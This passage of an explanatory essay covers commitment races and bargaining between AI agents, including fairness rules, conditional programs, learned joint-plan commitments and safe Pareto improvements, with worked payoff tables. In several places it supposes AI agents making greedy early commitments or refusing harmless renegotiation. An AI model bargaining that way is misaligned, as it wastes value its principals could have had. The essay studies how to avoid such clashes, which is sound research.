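Kokotajlo replies to Yudkowsky that an agent following such a rule is not a consequentialist in the argument's sense, since it refuses money it could have. Kokotajlo agrees that truly rational agents would probably avoid the race, but is not confident that the AI systems people build will be like that. An AI might commit early, while it is still less wise than its designers in some relevant way.

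Anthony DiGiovanni raises another objection in the discussion of the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda. Yudkowsky's rule may not prevent an agent from committing to a greedy demand. Such a commitment would be irrational against an opponent known to follow the rule, but the greedy agent may have committed earlier, when it expected its opponent to follow some other policy.

The rule also needs an agreed standard of fairness. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve to punish bullying but define bullying by different solutions from bargaining theory. The Nash bargaining solution picks the division with the largest product of the two sides' gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain.

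The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions can differ even in a simple case. Suppose two parties divide $10, and the second can keep at most $5. The Nash solution, which maximizes the product of their shares, gives each party $5. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first party $6.67 and the second $3.33, which is two thirds of the most each could get. If each party refuses to accept less than it would get under the solution that favors it, they never agree.

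Yudkowsky's rule reduces the damage. A responder that considers 5 dollars fair would accept a demand for 6.67 almost 75 percent of the time, so only about a quarter of the deals fail. But the demander still averages nearly 5 dollars and has little reason to change its mind. The responder could revise its idea of fairness after enough failures. Another reader of Samin's post points out that this may make the responder exploitable again, but that never revising could be very wasteful in negotiations with many issues.

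### Commitments that respond to the other side

All the commitments discussed so far fix a demand. An agent could instead make a *conditional commitment*, which binds it to different actions depending on what the other side has committed to. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes two agents, Alice and Bob, who each eventually choose a *program*. A program takes information about the other agent's program and determines what to demand and what to do if talks fail.

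In DiGiovanni's example, Alice's program demands the whole resource if it can prove that Bob's program would eventually accept that demand. Otherwise it accepts no less than half, and fights if they disagree. Alice therefore gets the whole resource against a program that accepts anything. Two copies of her program can settle on half each, since neither would agree to get nothing. If Bob's program is committed to demanding 70 percent, the two fight.

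In the model, *T* is the point when both agents know which single program the other has committed to. Before *T*, an agent can make partial commitments, such as delegating its later decisions to a successor that follows a particular decision theory, or putting norms of impartial bargaining into a model specification that others can audit. These let it influence the other side early and settle the details after it has learned more. This weakens the trade-off behind the race, because the agent no longer has to choose between a crude commitment now and none at all.

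An agent can also prevent itself from learning of the other's commitments. Suppose Alice plans to follow a sophisticated program but can't yet prove that she will. Bob might commit to a high demand in the meantime, but only if he expects her to find out and give way. If she makes herself unreachable and shows him that she has, she removes his reason to commit, but there is a danger that he may do the same.

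DiGiovanni assumes that commitments are fully credible, that neither side has private information, and that only two agents interact at a time, but doesn't assume that the agents reach an equilibrium. The model leaves out the choices of the AIs' developers, so it provides little evidence about which programs training would produce.

Conditional programs can still clash. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, give the example of two AI assistants arranging a meeting between their principals. The first slot is worth 3 to one principal and 1 to the other, the second is worth 1 and 3, and a third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both principals get nothing. Each principal thinks the other will probably send a program that gives way to an unconditional demand, so each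 sends a program that always insists on its own principal's favorite slot, and they don't meet.

### Learning to sign joint plans

A simpler kind of conditional commitment takes effect only if everyone agrees to it. In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) trained agents to use one. In each round, every agent first proposes an action for itself. Each agent then sees all the proposals and decides whether to commit to the joint plan. If all of them commit, the environment carries out the plan. Otherwise, every agent acts freely.

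This removes the advantage of going first, since a proposal binds nobody until the others accept it. The agents also don't have to read each other's code.

Zhu and colleagues trained agents with a policy gradient that also accounts for how an agent's proposal changes the other agents' willingness to commit. In one version, they also penalized proposals that would leave any agent worse off than acting freely.

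| Game | What self-interest favors without a plan | What the trained agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Both defect and get −2 each | Both cooperated and got −1 each |
| Grid game, 16 steps | Each advances, gaining 1 per square and costing the other 2 | Both learned to stay back |
| Repeated conflict game, 16 steps | Both get 0 | They took turns, averaging 0.5 a step |
| Public goods game, 2 to 10 players | Nobody contributes | Most contributed, and over 99% of joint plans won agreement |

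In the conflict game, one agent can gain 2 in a step only if the other loses 1, so no single-step plan benefits both. The agents found the solution only when Zhu and colleagues let them commit to several steps at once. Agents trained independently ended up defecting in the prisoner's dilemma, and none of the comparison methods learned to cooperate in the grid game.

In each of these games, one action is best for each agent whatever the others do, so everyone can predict what will happen without an agreement. Chicken has no such action. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) points out that each driver may expect to go straight while the other swerves, and then no joint plan looks like an improvement to both. An agent could also be stubborn at the second stage by refusing to sign any plan that gives it less than 8 dollars out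 of 10.

### Making a clash less harmful

A *safe Pareto improvement* avoids the question of who should give way. A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves nobody worse off and at least one party better off. It is safe if this is true no matter how the parties would otherwise have bargained.

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, illustrate the idea with two countries that both want a desert with oil. Each sends a delegate, who chooses whether to demand the desert and whether to bring an army. Each delegate does better with an army whatever the other side does, so both bring one, and if both demand the desert, the countries go to war.

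The countries can instead tell their delegates to leave the armies at home but to treat a clash of demands as if it were as bad as war. The delegates then face the same choice as before, but a clash does far less damage.

| Delegates' choices | Payoffs with armies | Payoffs as unarmed delegates count them | Real payoffs without armies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only the first demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
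| Only the second demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

In the random equilibrium, each delegate demands the desert a quarter of the time, so they clash once in 16 encounters. The instruction raises each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. But the countries don't need to know these probabilities, since neither loses in any row of the table.

The result depends on Oesterheld and Conitzer's assumptions that the delegates never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. The instructions must also be public and binding, and each must apply only if the other country gives a matching one. Otherwise a country could send its army against an unarmed neighbor.

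AI agents seem well suited to such instructions because a developer chooses what to reward and could score a harmless clash as −3 in training. It would take experiments to find out whether the agent would then bargain as it does when a clash is really harmful. If it learned to treat unarmed clashes as harmless, it would demand more often and might carry the habit into negotiations with parties that had made no such arrangement.

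In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's version, the players first commit to real actions and payments for each combination of symbolic moves, called tokens, and then choose their tokens. The resulting payoffs must be better than the original ones but have the same structure. This version doesn't require agents to value anything falsely. In tests on randomly generated games, such improvements were considerably more common when the players could pay each other.

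The ten-dollar game of Chicken shows a limit of the method. Three of its four outcomes already divide the full ten dollars, so neither player can do better than in those outcomes unless the other does worse. The token game may only rescale each player's payoffs and add a constant. If 8 must stay 8 and 2 must stay 2, no other payoff can change, so a clash still pays zero.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld avoid this by bringing in an outsider. Suppose the two players always make a real deal worth ten dollars, but sell the outsider the right to all ten whenever their tokens clash. If the outsider expects a clash 36 percent of the time, as in the random equilibrium, this right is worth 3.60 dollars. Each player receives half the price in advance, which raises its average payoff from 3.20 dollars to 5. The advance is the same whatever tokens the players choose, so it doesn't affect how they bargain.

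### Why agents might still refuse

An agent might expect that accepting a fallback will weaken its position. DiGiovanni and colleagues study this problem for programs that can read each other's code. Their *renegotiation programs* first work out what the two original programs would do. If those actions would clash and both sides specify the same fallback, they use it. Otherwise, each follows its original program. In the meeting example, the assistants could renegotiate to the third slot and get 1 each instead of nothing.

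They prove that each player prefers to be willing to renegotiate at least as far as the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient outcome. The proof assumes that players choose their programs independently and don't expect opponents to punish them for being willing to renegotiate. In Chicken, this would guarantee each player only 2 dollars, so up to 6 of the 10 dollars could still be lost.

The fallback may also encourage greed. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that an agent might demand 60 percent instead of 50 because it expects a clash to do little harm. An opponent will therefore want proof that its participation doesn't raise the agent's demands. This requires knowing what the agent would have demanded if the opponent had not participated, which is hard to establish from a neural network's weights. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) looks for safe Pareto improvements that need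 less inspection, using promises whose breach the other side can detect from how the game was played.

Early commitments can also rule out these arrangements. If a developer trains an agent to seem firm by rejecting any renegotiation, the agent will also refuse the harmless fallback. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether current models recommend such commitments without considering the alternatives.
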